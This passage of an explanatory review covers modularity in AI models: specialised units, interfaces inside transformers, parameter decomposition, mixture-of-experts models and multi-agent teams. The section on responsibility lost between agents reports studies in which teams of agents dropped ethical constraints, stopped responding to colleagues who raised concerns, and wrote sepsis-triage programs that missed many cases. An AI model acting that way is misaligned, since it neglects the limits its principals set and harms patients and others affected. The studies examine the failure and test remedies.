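The average of 25.9 depends heavily on formal reasoning, which supplies 380 of the 580 same-domain combinations because it has the most tasks. If the four domains counted equally, the average would be about 19. The difference between the two columns was not statistically significant for social reasoning, one of the abilities for which the earlier searches had mixed results.

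The losses are large partly because of how the researchers disabled the units. They gave each unit the activation it would have had for the other version of the problem, which pushes the model towards the wrong answer. When they instead set the activations to zero in one model, the losses within domains fell to 8.5 points for language, 6.2 for formal reasoning, 3.7 for physical reasoning and 1.5 for social reasoning. Losses in other domains were below one point, so the units were still specialised, but the model kept most of its performance without them.

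In one example, Han and colleagues asked a model how a rubber band left in a hot car would differ from one kept at room temperature. When they disabled its language units, it got the physics right but made grammatical mistakes, and when they disabled its physical reasoning units instead, it drew the wrong conclusions in good grammar. They disabled 5 per cent of the units for this demonstration, many more than in the main tests.

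### Could shared vocabulary explain the pattern?

Tasks in the same domain use similar words. Social problems mention people and feelings, physical problems mention objects and materials, and seven of the nine physical tasks share a template. Units that respond only to a topic might therefore appear on several lists in the same domain.

To test this, Han and colleagues grouped the tasks by the similarity of their texts, using four measures that ranged from shared words to the meaning of whole sentences. The best of these groupings scored 0.39 for agreement with the four domains, compared with 0.78 for groupings based on units. Tasks in the same domain also shared more units than the similarity of their texts would predict. This extra overlap was 0.38 to 0.47 standard deviations with three of the measures, but only 0.14 with the measure of sentence meaning. Similar meaning therefore seems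 to explain some, but not all, of the pattern.

These controls compare only the questions, not the answers. Attribution patching scored the units at the last step before the answer, where a unit that helps to produce numbers could matter for every arithmetic task. Similar answers can't fully explain the overlap, since arithmetic also shares many units with tasks about computer code, some of which have answers such as "apple" or "win". But a control for the answers would make the result more convincing.

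The researchers also ran the whole analysis on GPT-2, an early language model with 124 million parameters. It solved both versions of a problem in 77 per cent of the language pairs, but in only 3 to 9 per cent of the reasoning pairs, where guessing would give 25 per cent. It usually gave the same answer to both versions of a reasoning problem. Its units separated language from everything else but did not clearly separate the three kinds of reasoning. The texts alone evidently don't produce the full pattern in every model. However, GPT-2 is nearly 200 times smaller than the smallest of the six main models and probably represents the meanings of words less precisely. A better comparison would be a model that understands the words as well as the main models do but can't solve the problems.

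### Units that every task needs

Ji, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Tiny Brains, Giant Impact*, looked for general-purpose units rather than specialised ones. They gave models four prompts, covering general knowledge, mathematics, programming and several languages, and kept only the units that were among the most active for all four, which they call "keystone neurons". One model with 8 billion parameters had 90 of them, about one unit in 14,000. Disabling these 90 reduced the model's score on all four kinds of test to zero, while disabling 90 random units made little difference.

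A score of zero on multiple-choice questions is worse than guessing, so the model had probably stopped giving usable answers, regardless of what information it retained. The scores were still zero when Ji and colleagues held each keystone unit at its average activation, so these units do more than supply a constant signal.

Attribution patching could easily miss such units. They are very active whatever the prompt, so their activations may hardly change between two versions of a problem, and they would score close to zero, like unit C. The 3.0 per cent overlap between domains may therefore understate how much the domains share. This doesn't contradict the evidence for specialised units, because a model could have both kinds, just as a body has specialised organs that all depend on the heart.

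### Letting a program choose the groups

In *Discovering Decoupled Function Modules in Large Language Models*, Yu, Li and colleagues (2026) had a program sort units and texts into groups at the same time, rather than starting from abilities chosen by researchers, as the earlier studies in this section did. The program moved one unit or text at a time to find groups whose units were highly active on their texts, while avoiding very small groups. In models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters, the groups matched recognisable subjects such as programming, mathematics and writing. With 20 groups instead of 10, the writing group split into creative, formal and professional writing.

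The method assigns every unit to exactly one group, so it would produce separate groups in any model. In Yu and colleagues' chart, each group is most active on its own texts, but the program was designed to produce that pattern. A better test is whether the groups' average activations can be used to identify the kind of text the model is reading. With ten groups in the largest model, a simple classifier was right 75 per cent of the time. Groups from a standard sorting method did nearly as well, at 71 per cent, so the test gives little reason to prefer one division over another. The evidence also covers only which units are active together, not what the model would lose without them.

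### Separation that single units don't show

Looking at single units may also miss specialisation, because a function can have its own subspace even when every unit takes part in several functions. Saha and colleagues compared groups of units with subspaces found by a rotation or by a linear map, which can also stretch and skew the space. They studied recurrent networks, which process an input step by step and feed their activations back into themselves. Ablation confirmed that some functions in these networks had separate subspaces but not separate groups of units.

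For larger models, Saha and colleagues used a different kind of test. In image models they looked for one subspace for content (what a picture shows) and another for style. In language models they looked for one for grammar and another for meaning. They then took a picture or sentence and checked whether its nearest neighbours in each subspace matched it in the intended way. A score of 0 means that the intended subspace found matches no more often than the other one, and a score of 1 means that only the intended subspace found any. These are the results for the single nearest neighbour in one image model and one language model:

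| How the researchers chose the parts | Content | Style | Grammar | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Groups of units | 0.01 | 0.07 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Subspaces, after a rotation | 0.14 | 0.75 | 0.85 | 0.48 |
| Subspaces, after a linear map | 0.31 | 0.86 | 0.95 | 0.79 |

Subspaces separate these properties much better than groups of units do, but not always completely. The content score of 0.31 means that the style subspace still gave 69 content matches for every 100 from the content subspace. In ResNets, a family of older image models, the method hardly separated style at all.

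These tests show where information is in a model, but not whether the model uses it there. In the recurrent networks that judged motion or colour, for example, disabling a direction that predicted the motion well made almost no difference. Saha and colleagues propose an experiment they did not run, which is to remove the content subspace from an image model and see whether it can still judge textures but no longer recognise objects.

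A program that can choose any linear map might also create a separation that the model doesn't have. Besides running the checks on recurrent networks, Saha and colleagues shuffled the content and style labels in an image model, and the separation disappeared. They also tried to separate the exact content of a picture of a digit from which digit it was. The method failed, as it should, because the content determines the digit. These checks make it unlikely that the method would find separation no matter what it was given. Some of the maps stretched one direction about ten thousand times more than another, so they could pick up differences too small to matter to the rest of the model, but the method also found separation with milder maps.

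Even when a network clearly separated two tasks, they still shared a lot of it. In the motion and colour networks, accuracy was about 87 per cent on both tasks. Disabling the motion subspace reduced it to 51 per cent for motion, about the same as guessing, but only to 84 per cent for colour. Disabling everything outside the two subspaces reduced accuracy to 72 per cent on both tasks.

### Why models specialise, and what their units exchange

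The evidence for specialised units is strong for language, good for formal and physical reasoning, and weak for social reasoning. Han and colleagues think interference causes units to specialise. If the same units handled arithmetic and grammar, the two kinds of signal could get mixed up, and learning one could damage the other. This is the argument from specialisation, and it would explain why units specialise even though training doesn't penalise activity. But the study compared finished models, so it didn't test what caused the specialisation.

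Their own example of interference is a detective novel. To predict the words near the end, a model may have to deduce who is guilty, understand the suspects' motives and work out whether a bullet could have come through the window. Separate units might keep these calculations from disturbing one another, but deducing who is guilty depends on the other two. The specialised units may therefore have to exchange a lot of information, like the surgeon and the anaesthetist. An ablation test can't rule this out, because it doesn't measure what the units send to one another. Han and colleagues leave it to later work to find out how the language units pass information to the reasoning units.

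## Are the interfaces inside AI models narrow?

Ablation tests show that language models have specialised parts, but not whether these parts exchange little with one another, as modules would.

### A channel that every part shares

A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and processes them in a series of layers. For each token it keeps a long list of numbers, called the residual stream, which runs through all the layers. Each layer contains attention heads, which bring in information from earlier tokens, and ordinary units. Every head and unit reads from the stream and adds its result back in. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) explains that because these results are added together, the output of any part can influence any later part, even one many layers away.

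A shared channel can still carry selective signals, as the bloodstream does with hormones, even though it sounds like the opposite of a narrow interface. An attention head's weights determine what it reads from the residual stream and where in the stream it writes.

If a model's residual stream is 4,096 numbers wide and an attention head has dimension 128, the head compresses what it reads into 128 numbers, then maps them back to 4,096 numbers in a fixed way. Its output therefore always stays within the same 128 dimensions, or about 3 per cent of the stream. A single unit reads from one direction and writes to one.

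Even with this limit, the head can send about 425 bits per token if each of the 128 numbers can take ten distinguishable values. Together, the 32 such heads in a layer can write to the whole stream. A specialised group of 2,000 units can write to up to 2,000 directions, nearly half of the stream. The design of a transformer therefore allows narrow interfaces but doesn't require them, so we have to look at how a trained model uses the available directions.

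### Which parts can reach each other

In *The Communication Map of a Transformer*, Wang (2026) used only the model's weights to calculate how well each part's output lines up with what each later part reads. For two single units, the score is the absolute value of the cosine of the angle between the direction one writes to and the direction the other reads from. A score of 1 means the whole signal gets through, and 0 means none does.

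Two random directions in a stream with 4,096 dimensions typically have a cosine similarity of about 1/64 in size, so a unit picks up less than 2 per cent of an unrelated signal. But if 4,096 units each wrote an equally strong signal in a random direction, the unit would typically pick up as much from them combined as from the one signal it is tuned to. Simon's phrase for interactions in nearly decomposable systems, "weak but not negligible", would describe this interference well.

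Wang mapped seven models with up to 6.9 billion parameters. Between 70 and 89 per cent of the pairs of heads had scores far from those expected by chance, either because their directions were strongly aligned or because they overlapped less than chance would predict. The heads also formed communities. In one model, a single community contained all five induction heads, which let the model copy whatever followed an earlier occurrence of the current token. Disabling that community removed 95 per cent of the model's ability to copy from its prompt. In six models, deleting just two dimensions of the stream removed 82 to 96 per cent of this ability.

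"Far from chance" means at least two standard deviations, which can be a small difference. For two heads that each use 64 directions equally in a stream 768 wide, a squared score 4 per cent above or below the chance level would count. The map shows which channels the weights allow, but not what passes through them. Deleting two dimensions proves that copying needs them, but doesn't rule out that the heads exchange something else as well.

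### Would modules agree on a format?

*Internal Interfaces Are a High-Priority Interpretability Target*, an essay from the AI safety community, argues that modules inside a model should come to exchange messages in a consistent format. Its example is a customer who orders sculptures from an artist. If there are only a few possible sculptures, the customer and artist can number them, as long as "1" always means the same sculpture. If there are too many to list, they can describe each sculpture by its parts.

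Suppose a sculpture has five figures, each with one of ten expressions and one of ten heights. There are ten billion possible sculptures, but an order needs only ten entries. The artist only has to learn what the ten expressions and ten heights mean. Someone who worked out this format could read every order sent to the artist, and could change an order with few side effects because the channel exists only to carry orders. The essay therefore recommends that researchers study interfaces before anything else in a model.

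A commenter who had spent five years reading the source code of MySQL, a widely used database program, doubted that working software needs clear modules. One MySQL function is more than 1,500 lines long, refers to hundreds of variables and is involved in almost every search of the database. It grew this way over twenty years of optimisation, because the easiest fix is usually to reuse an existing variable. The commenter expected neural networks to develop similarly, with each unit connected to any other that provides useful information.

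Another commenter replied that 1,500 lines are a small part of the whole program. The function's comments divide it into five phases, and each of its conditions uses perhaps four to eight of the hundreds of terms available. The two commenters partly disagreed about what counts as modular. The second also raised a separate problem, that a sparse interface may carry nothing that people have a concept for. This commenter thought nobody had yet shown whether sparse interfaces are also the understandable ones.

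The argument assumes that a model has modules, so it can't be evidence that it does. A consistent format can also be very wide. Consistency is easier to defend, because a part with fixed weights reads the same directions every time. But different parts may read different formats, and according to the essay, this is likely for the many small decision-making parts that would draw on a model's knowledge of the world.

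### A message that fits on a line

One exchange between heads does look like the kind of message the essay describes. *Talking Heads* (Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick, 2024) studied how GPT-2 small completes sentences such as "Then, John and Mary went to the store. John gave a drink to", where the next word should be "Mary". A "mover" head copies one of the names, and "inhibition" heads in earlier layers make it pay less attention to the name that occurs twice.

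Each inhibition head can write to 64 dimensions of a 768-dimensional stream, but its signal to the mover head ran mostly through one or two of them. Removing the most important dimension from a single head usually weakened the mover head's preference for the right name by 7 to 14 per cent. When the researchers moved a head's output along this dimension, the mover head avoided the first name at one end and the second name at the other. This happened whatever the names were, so the signal evidently indicates a position in the text.

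The same team found that a narrow channel can become overloaded. GPT-2 uses a three-dimensional part of the stream to keep track of items in a list. When a list is long, the items crowd this space and the model recalls the wrong ones. Intervening in the mechanism often improved accuracy by more than 20 per cent. Supporters of integration would expect a narrow interface to cause this kind of loss.

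Merullo and colleagues began with pairs of heads that earlier work had shown to interact, so we can't infer from their results how common narrow channels are. They looked for a narrow channel in three kinds of exchange and found one in two of them. They also found that scores for whole heads, like those in Wang's map, did not reliably pick out pairs known to interact. This is because a narrow channel has little effect on the score for a whole head. If one of a head's 64 equally strong output directions lines up perfectly with one of another head's 64 input directions, and the rest are random, the squared score rises only about 16 per cent above chance. A map of whole heads could therefore easily hide the narrowest channels among pairs whose scores differ from chance for other reasons.

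### Cutting the connections between clusters

Golechha, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025), in *Studying Cross-cluster Modularity in Neural Networks*, measured how much of a layer's connection strength lies within clusters of units. They squared each weight, so strong connections counted for more. When they divided a layer of an image-recognition network into two clusters, only 60 per cent of the total squared weight was within the clusters, compared with 50 per cent for a random division. Results for a small language model were similar.

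They then trained networks with a penalty on connections between clusters. The separated clusters were no more specialised than arbitrary groups of units in ordinary networks, so wide interfaces were not the only thing that kept clusters from specialising. The penalty did shrink circuits, the sets of connections a network needs for each kind of answer. On the image task, circuits in the ordinary network had 61 per cent more parameters on average. The penalty applied to fewer than 0.4 per cent of the network's parameters, so it must have changed how the network arranged the others.

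Separated clusters can still depend on one another. In a version of GPT-2 trained this way, Golechha and colleagues switched off all but one of the four clusters in a layer. For about 80 per cent of the samples, no single cluster was enough to produce the right answer. As in Béna and Goodman's small networks, connections are a poor guide to function. They are also a poor guide to traffic, though this study did not measure it.

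### Splitting the weights into components

All these studies treat heads or units as the parts, although a computation may be spread over many of them. Parameter decomposition aims to find better parts by splitting a model's weights into components that add up to the original weights, with only a few components needed for any given input.

For example, suppose a tiny network turns two numbers, x and y, into 2x + y and x + 2y. It uses all four weights for almost any input. We can split the same calculation into two components:

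- one adds 1.5 × (x + y) to both outputs;
- the other adds 0.5 × (x − y) to the first output and subtracts it from the second.

Together the two components give exactly the original answers. If x and y are both 3, the component that uses the difference contributes nothing, and both outputs are 9. If x is 3 and y is −3, only that component matters. A network that seems to use all of its parts all the time may therefore have components that it uses only occasionally.

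The attribution-based version appeared in early 2025. *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (Christensen and Smith, 2025) describes how it estimates each component's influence on the answer, keeps a fixed number of the most influential components and trains the components so that those kept are enough to produce the answer. Each component is as large as the whole model, so a hundred components take a hundred times as much memory as the model.

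The stochastic version, from later that year, uses much smaller pieces. Each belongs to a single table of weights, reads one direction and writes one direction. A table of 768 by 3,072 weights has about 2.4 million entries, but describing one piece takes only 3,840 numbers. A second network learns to predict which pieces an input needs. During training, the method removes random amounts of the other pieces and checks that the answer stays the same.

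Christensen and Smith applied this version to a two-layer network that had to find an earlier symbol and copy the one after it. In five of the six tables of weights, one piece was enough. The table that carried the copied symbol needed 11 pieces and used about five of them at a time. The symbol was one of 128, so the message contained at most 7 bits. This is one of the few cases where we can compare a message's content with the number of directions it takes up, though only in a toy network.

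Random removal can miss errors. Suppose there are 100 supposedly unneeded pieces, of which 50 each raise an output by 1 and 50 each lower it by 1. Removing all of them leaves the output unchanged. Removing a random half typically shifts it by about 5, but removing only the pieces that raise it lowers it by 50. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) therefore added an adversarial test, in which a program searches for the most damaging combination of pieces to remove.

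They applied it to a language model with four layers and 67 million parameters. The method had room for 38,912 pieces and used 9,972 of them. On average, a token needed 205, or about 2 per cent. How well the pieces reproduce the model depends on which ones we keep:

| What is kept | Prediction error | Equivalent to the original model after |
|---|---|---|
| The original weights | 2.71 | all of its training |
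| All the pieces | 2.72 | 82% of its training |
| The needed pieces and random amounts of the rest | 2.84 | 27% |
| Only the needed pieces | 2.94 | 12% |

The 2 per cent of pieces therefore account for much of what the model does, but they leave out what it learned in most of its training. The decomposition also fails when an adversary searches long enough for the worst combination. After 20 steps of searching, the predictions differed from the original by 0.83, on a scale where 0 means identical, and after 320 steps they differed by 40. Bushnaq and colleagues want the decomposition to be more robust than this, but not completely robust, because an adversary can exploit tiny amounts of noise in parts that an input hardly uses.

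One example shows how much the adversarial test matters. After "The princess lost", the model gives the word "her" a probability of 59 per cent. Six pieces are enough to raise that to 90 per cent. Some carry the information that a princess is female to the next word, and the others detect the verb and make a pronoun more likely. When the adversary can choose what the pieces outside these two apparent modules do, the probability falls below 0.05 per cent, because nothing suppresses the pathways that lead to other words. An account that withstands the adversary better needs 150 pieces, and the adversary can still lower the probability to 44 per cent.

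The decomposition also weakens the argument from the width of a single head. Most of the attention pieces span several heads. Looking back at the previous token, for instance, involves most of the heads in one layer, and these heads seem to read largely different directions. Bushnaq and colleagues suggest that this may let the model read more than one head could. The model has six heads of dimension 128 per layer and a stream 768 wide, so a behaviour that used all six could read the entire stream.

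The first attempt to edit an interface, which the essay claims is easy, had mixed results. The team changed the direction that one piece writes to, so that the model would complete every emoticon as a surprised face. This worked, but ordinary fine-tuning on 947 examples had fewer side effects. The team had also picked a favourable task, choosing emoticons because a few pieces dealt almost exclusively with them.

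### How the components interact

Needing few pieces at a time is closer to specialisation than to modularity, since 205 pieces could all still exchange a lot of information. Bushnaq and colleagues traced how strongly one piece influences another on particular sentences, but these traces don't show how the receiving piece combines its inputs, and they can underestimate some influences.

They also roughly measured how much pieces inside the layers interact. The measure multiplies two overlaps: how much two pieces feed into the same units, and how often both are important and strongly active on the same token. For example, overlaps of 0.5 and 0.1 give an interaction of 0.05, on a scale where a piece's interaction with itself is 1. Most pairs in the first layer scored far below 1. The high scores came mainly from pieces in the same group and from a few pieces that interact with nearly everything.

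This resembles Simon's building, with strong exchange inside each room and weak exchange between rooms, plus a few corridors. The result is encouraging for anyone who hopes to find modules, though some of the pattern was bound to appear, because the program had grouped pieces that tend to be important at the same time and the measure gives such pieces higher scores. Another layer had many more interactions, possibly because the decomposition had gone wrong there. The researchers call the measure crude and preliminary, and it doesn't account for how much an interaction affects the answer.

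### What nobody has counted

Researchers have mapped the channels that weights permit in models of up to 6.9 billion parameters, established what a few channels carry in GPT-2 small, and estimated interactions in a model with 67 million parameters. *Unveiling the Reasoning Process of Large Language Models* (2026) uses mutual information to study how later layers depend on what earlier ones wrote. It covers layers rather than specialised groups, and two layers can share information without either sending it to the other. None of this work compares how many bits specialised groups in a large language model exchange with each other to how many are exchanged within each group.

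Han and his co-authors have already listed the units that matter most for language and for physical reasoning, so the groups for such a test exist. Researchers could replace what the language units write to the stream with what they write for other texts, and measure how much the reasoning units respond, as the intervention measures require. They would then have to repeat this between two halves of each group. Until someone does, we can call these groups specialised, but we don't know whether they are modules.

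## Does dividing an AI system into modules cost performance?

Engineers can build one AI system with modules and another without, give both the same task and compare the results. This comparison is impossible with bodies and rarely possible with firms. Some researchers have divided a single model into groups of units, and others have divided a job among several models.

### How a mixture of experts works

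In an ordinary transformer, every unit processes every token. A mixture of experts replaces the units in each layer with many small parallel networks, called experts, and adds a router that activates only a few of them for each token. The model can then store more knowledge without doing more calculation per token.

Wang, Bhagia and Min (2026), in *EMO*, found that the experts in a standard model specialise in surface features rather than subjects such as medicine or law. They grouped tokens by which experts the router favoured, and the groups were categories such as prepositions, proper names and forms of the verb "to be". A text about kidney disease contains all of these, so it needs experts of nearly every kind.

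This probably happens because the router chooses experts separately for each token, and nothing in training rewards it for using the same experts throughout a document. Standard training even discourages such consistency by penalizing the router for using some experts more than others. Training programs usually calculate this penalty over just a few documents at a time, which pushes the tokens of each document towards different experts.

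The standard model resembles a firm with departments for buying, manufacturing and selling, where every product needs all three. Wang and colleagues wanted groups of experts that could each handle a subject by themselves, more like a firm's product divisions.

### One pool of experts for each document

In their model, EMO, all the tokens in a document have to use experts from one shared pool. The router first gives each expert a probability for each token. The program averages these over the whole document and keeps the experts with the highest averages, and each token then chooses among those. Here is an invented example with four experts, a pool of two and one active expert per token:

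| Token | Expert A | Expert B | Expert C | Expert D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "the" | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| "liver" | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0 |
| "stores" | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Average | 0.37 | 0.37 | 0.10 | 0.17 |

A standard model would send "the" to expert D, but in EMO the pool contains only A and B, so "the" has to go to A. The experts that handle medical text therefore also learn to handle common words, just as a firm with product divisions needs a purchasing office in each. EMO is not given the subject of each document, and the method relies on most documents keeping to one subject.

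Wang and colleagues trained EMO and a standard model of the same design on 1 trillion tokens. Each model has 14 billion parameters and 128 experts per layer, but uses only eight experts and about 1 billion parameters per token. For EMO, they calculated the penalty for uneven expert use over many documents at once, so that the penalty spread different documents, rather than the tokens of one document, across the experts.

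They also varied the size of the pool at random during training. A shorter test used MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects. A model that always trained with pools of 32 experts scored 36.6 per cent when it used 32 experts and 33.6 per cent when it used all 128. Training with random pool sizes raised these scores to 37.0 and 38.1 per cent, respectively.

EMO's experts did specialise in subjects. When Wang and colleagues grouped its tokens the same way, the groups included health, news reporting and US politics.

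### What EMO loses

To test whether the groups could work alone, Wang and colleagues kept only the experts that the router favoured on a few example questions from a subject. With a quarter of its experts left, EMO lost about 1 percentage point and the standard model about 10. With an eighth left, the losses were about 3 and 15 points. The full standard model scores 42.4 per cent on MMLU and guessing scores 25, so a loss of 15 points leaves it little better than guessing.

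This is better evidence for modules than an ablation test that disables specialised units, because the researchers kept the specialised part and removed almost everything else, which is closer to transplanting a pancreas. Removing the other experts lowered the score on these questions by only about a point.

However, each of these tests covers one subject. The averages leave out the "other" category, which holds questions that fit nowhere else. On those questions, groups of experts from a version of EMO with less training did worse than small models trained from scratch. Wang and colleagues take this as a sign that EMO's abilities are localised. It also means that a small group of experts is a poor choice for work that covers many subjects.

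They describe the full EMO model as matching the standard one, but their own results put it slightly behind on four of five sets of tests:

| Tests | Standard model | EMO |
|---|---|---|
| Nine multiple-choice tests | 63.9 | 63.1 |
| Five tests with written answers | 59.7 | 57.9 |
| MMLU | 42.4 | 42.8 |
| MMLU-Pro, a harder version | 19.3 | 18.5 |
| GSM8K, school mathematics | 13.9 | 12.0 |

The average difference is about 1 point, but in mathematics EMO's score was 14 per cent lower than the standard model's. EMO was behind on the same four sets in shorter training runs, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. Both models are small and weak by current standards, so the loss could be different in a large model.

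EMO is also a test of the argument that modules make a system easier to change. Wang and colleagues trained a group of 32 experts further and put it back into the full model. The full model improved, but not to the level of the group on its own. Modules also worked less well when they were added late. A standard model that followed the shared-pool rule only in a final 50 billion tokens of training lost 3.5 points on MMLU when cut to 32 experts, compared with 1.4 for EMO.

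### Modules that compete for each picture

Rossigneux and Haroun (2026), in *Sparse Competition during Training For the Emergence of Specialized Modules*, split the 512 units in one layer of a small image classifier into four modules and, for each picture, switched off all but the most strongly active module. Training rewarded the network for choosing clearly between modules on each picture and for using all four about equally overall. Without the second reward, a module selected often early on would get most of the training and could end up being selected for every picture.

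The divided network correctly classified 57.84 per cent of photographs from 100 classes, and the undivided one 58.77 per cent. The difference is not much larger than the variation between runs. In the divided network, the choice of module gave 0.94 bits of information about the class, out of a possible 2. In the undivided network, knowing which quarter of the layer was most active gave 0.05 bits. The modules were therefore much more specialised than the quarters of the undivided layer.

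The loss depended on which layer was divided. In single runs, dividing an early layer lowered accuracy from 58.80 to 57.16 per cent, while dividing either of the next two layers raised it slightly. This fits Shi and colleagues' experiment, in which the first layer stayed the least specialised, and EMO, whose early layers hardly distinguish between subjects. Early processing seems to be useful for almost everything, so there is less to gain from splitting it up.

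Rossigneux and Haroun also trained networks with all the modules active. These modules still came to prefer certain classes, but they did not work reliably alone. Conversely, a network trained with one module at a time fell from 58.06 to 53.54 per cent when all four were active. The specialised units that researchers have found in ordinary language models were also trained together, so they may not work alone either.

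### Teams of AI agents

An AI agent is a language model that works in steps, using tools such as a search engine and reading the results before deciding what to do next. Several agents can divide a job as company departments do, with messages in ordinary language as their interfaces. People can read these messages, unlike the signals inside a model. If the agents are copies of one model, they share a vocabulary from the start, so they avoid the choice firms face between private and common codes. But each agent has only its own instructions and what it has read so far.

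Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system*, from 2025, describes a system in which a lead agent plans the research and gives separate questions to other agents, which search at the same time and report back. On Anthropic's internal test, this system did 90.2 per cent better than a single agent. One task was to find all the board members of the information technology companies in the S&P 500. The multi-agent system succeeded by splitting up the search, while the single agent searched slowly, one step at a time, and failed.

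The team also had a much larger token budget. According to Anthropic, single agents use about four times as many tokens as a chat, and teams use about 15 times as many as a chat. On a different test of web research, the number of tokens used explained 80 per cent of the variation in performance. Much of the team's advantage may therefore come from doing more work. But dividing the task among agents makes some of that extra work possible, because a single agent can process only a limited amount of text at once.

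The interfaces caused problems when they were too narrow. Early versions of the lead agent gave short instructions such as "research the semiconductor shortage". One agent studied the car industry's chip crisis of 2021 while two others duplicated each other's work on current supply chains. Anthropic found that each agent needed a clear objective, a format for its answer, advice on tools and sources, and limits to its task. It also warned that teams of agents were a poor fit for most programming, because the parts of a program depend too much on one another.

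### Teams with the same budget

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, gave single agents and teams the same total budget, tools and instructions. They tested nine models on six kinds of task. In the simplest team, the agents never communicated, and a program merely joined their answers together. In another, a coordinator assigned the work and checked the results. The last two columns show how each team's success rate compared with a single agent's:

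| Task | Single agent's success rate | Agents that don't communicate | Agents with a coordinator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | +57% | +81% |
| Web research | 31.8% | −35% | 0% |
| Office tasks | 62.9% | −11% | −1% |
| Repairing software | 52.2% | −15% | −3% |
| Work on a computer's command line | 34.4% | +2% | −19% |
| Crafting objects in Minecraft | 56.8% | −70% | −50% |

Financial analysis divides easily into separate tasks. One agent can study a company's official filings while another reads the news and a third looks at the company's operations, and the coordinator needs only their conclusions. Crafting an object in the video game Minecraft, however, is a short chain of steps. A single agent looks up the recipe, moves the ingredients and makes the object. In one example, a team gave one agent the recipe, another the inventory and a third the crafting, although only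 the third had anything useful to do. Their messages used up budget that a single agent would have used for the task.

The average change across all tasks and team designs was −0.3 per cent, but this average is a poor guide to any particular task. The narrowest interface was not always the best. At web research, agents that debated with one another as equals did 9 per cent better than a single agent, while agents that didn't communicate did 35 per cent worse.

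Kim and colleagues also concluded that teams bring little benefit once a single agent succeeds more than about 45 per cent of the time. The evidence for this threshold is weaker than for the effect of the task, because the statistical term behind it was no longer significant after they corrected for testing many factors. Single agents also did about equally well at financial analysis and command-line work, yet adding a coordinator greatly improved results in financial analysis and worsened them in command-line work.

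All the models date from 2025 or earlier. Newer ones can do more alone, which leaves less for a team to add, but they may also be better at working together. The software and command-line results come from only 20 tasks per combination of model and design, so small differences there mean little.

### Responsibility lost between agents

A team can do well on the goal it measures and neglect another. *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents and teams on 12 tasks in which business goals conflicted with ethical ones. Teams of Claude Opus 4.1 agents scored higher on business goals and lower on ethics than single agents. When a manager agent divided the work, it often left the ethical constraints out of the instructions for each part, and the agents then ignored them. Some agents raised concerns by email,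 but others stopped writing to them. Something similar happened at General Motors, where the people who decided about repairs didn't know the facts that made the fault dangerous.

With the newer Claude Opus 4.5, the gap almost disappeared in two of three settings but was as large as before in the third. Shen and colleagues found no such general gap in the GPT models they tested.

*Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) looked for the cause and a remedy. In one task, agents wrote a program to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Treating a patient cost $4,000 and discharging one cost $500. The program was supposed to catch at least 95 per cent of sepsis cases and keep the average cost below $1,000 per patient. It was impossible to do both. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, so the program had to treat at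 least 27 of them, and treating 27 and discharging everyone else would cost an average of $1,445 per patient.

The agents therefore had to choose which goal to sacrifice. In the basic team, a manager split the program into eight parts for eight programmers, who had no direct contact with one another. A more capable model didn't reliably make this team safer. With Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five Claude models tested, the team's programs caught 59 fewer of every 100 sepsis cases than a single agent's. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, the difference was about one case in 100. But on a second task, recommending news without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of any model, at 3 points.

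Agents in teams were less likely to test the whole program, notice the harm and try to fix it. The table gives the estimated gain in sepsis cases caught, compared with the basic team, and how much of that gain these three behaviours explain:

| Arrangement | Gain (percentage points) | Share explained |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 24 | 84% |
| Team with a group chat | 13 | 74% |
| Team with a safety lead | 26 | 76% |
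| Team with a safety document | 15 | 6% |
| Team with both a lead and a document | 32 | 62% |

The safety lead was one of the programmers, responsible for the whole system and allowed to change any part of it. The manager wrote the document before dividing the work, and it set out safety requirements for everyone. The document hardly changed how often agents tested the program, so Srinivasan and colleagues think it worked by making the agents more cautious. Combining the safety lead with the document was the most reliable remedy on both tasks. The gain from group chat was not statistically significant, and having agents review one another's work did not reliably help, even when their instructions stressed safety.

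A wider interface was therefore not enough, because someone also had to be responsible for what the parts did together. Having a safety lead means less information hiding, since the lead can inspect and change every module, but the other agents can still concentrate on their own parts.

The explanation is less certain than the remedy. Another AI model read the transcripts and judged whether agents had run tests, noticed the problem and tried to fix it. It knew how each run had ended, and although it was told not to reason backwards from the result, that knowledge may still have influenced its judgements. On the news task, these behaviours consistently explained part of the gap for only one model. The study also covers only Claude models.

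### When division pays

In *Where Should Complexity Go?*, written long before language-model agents, Bryson argued that communication should be the simplest part of a system of agents. Parts that need constant coordination belong inside one agent, where designers can connect them with ordinary programming. Separate agents make sense when communication is slow or uses a lot of resources. Bryson gives the example of a herd of deer. To direct another deer's every step, a deer would need to know how far the other can jump and how tired it is, so it is better to signal a general goal and leave the details to each animal.

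Agents that exchange text are in a similar position, because every message uses part of a limited budget and leaves something out. Suppose one handover in twenty loses a detail that the next agent needs. If ten agents work in a chain, there are nine handovers, and the chance that nothing is lost is 0.95⁹, or 63 per cent. If the ten steps are instead independent and each agent reports directly to a coordinator, an average of 9.5 of the ten results arrive intact, and each lost detail affects only one result.

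Larger teams of agents also need more coordination. Kim and colleagues estimate that a task that takes a single agent seven turns would take a team of six about 69 and a team of ten about 157, although they extrapolated these figures from smaller teams. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) reports that teams building applications used the fewest tokens per agent when they had about eight agents. The total number of tokens kept rising as teams grew, and token counts don't show whether the applications were any better.

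Dividing a model into modules is useful when people need only some of its abilities and can't fit all of it into memory. A hospital that needs only medical knowledge could use a quarter of EMO's experts and lose about a point of performance. Someone with enough memory for the whole model would get slightly better results from a standard one, but might still choose the modular model to be able to inspect or update its parts separately.

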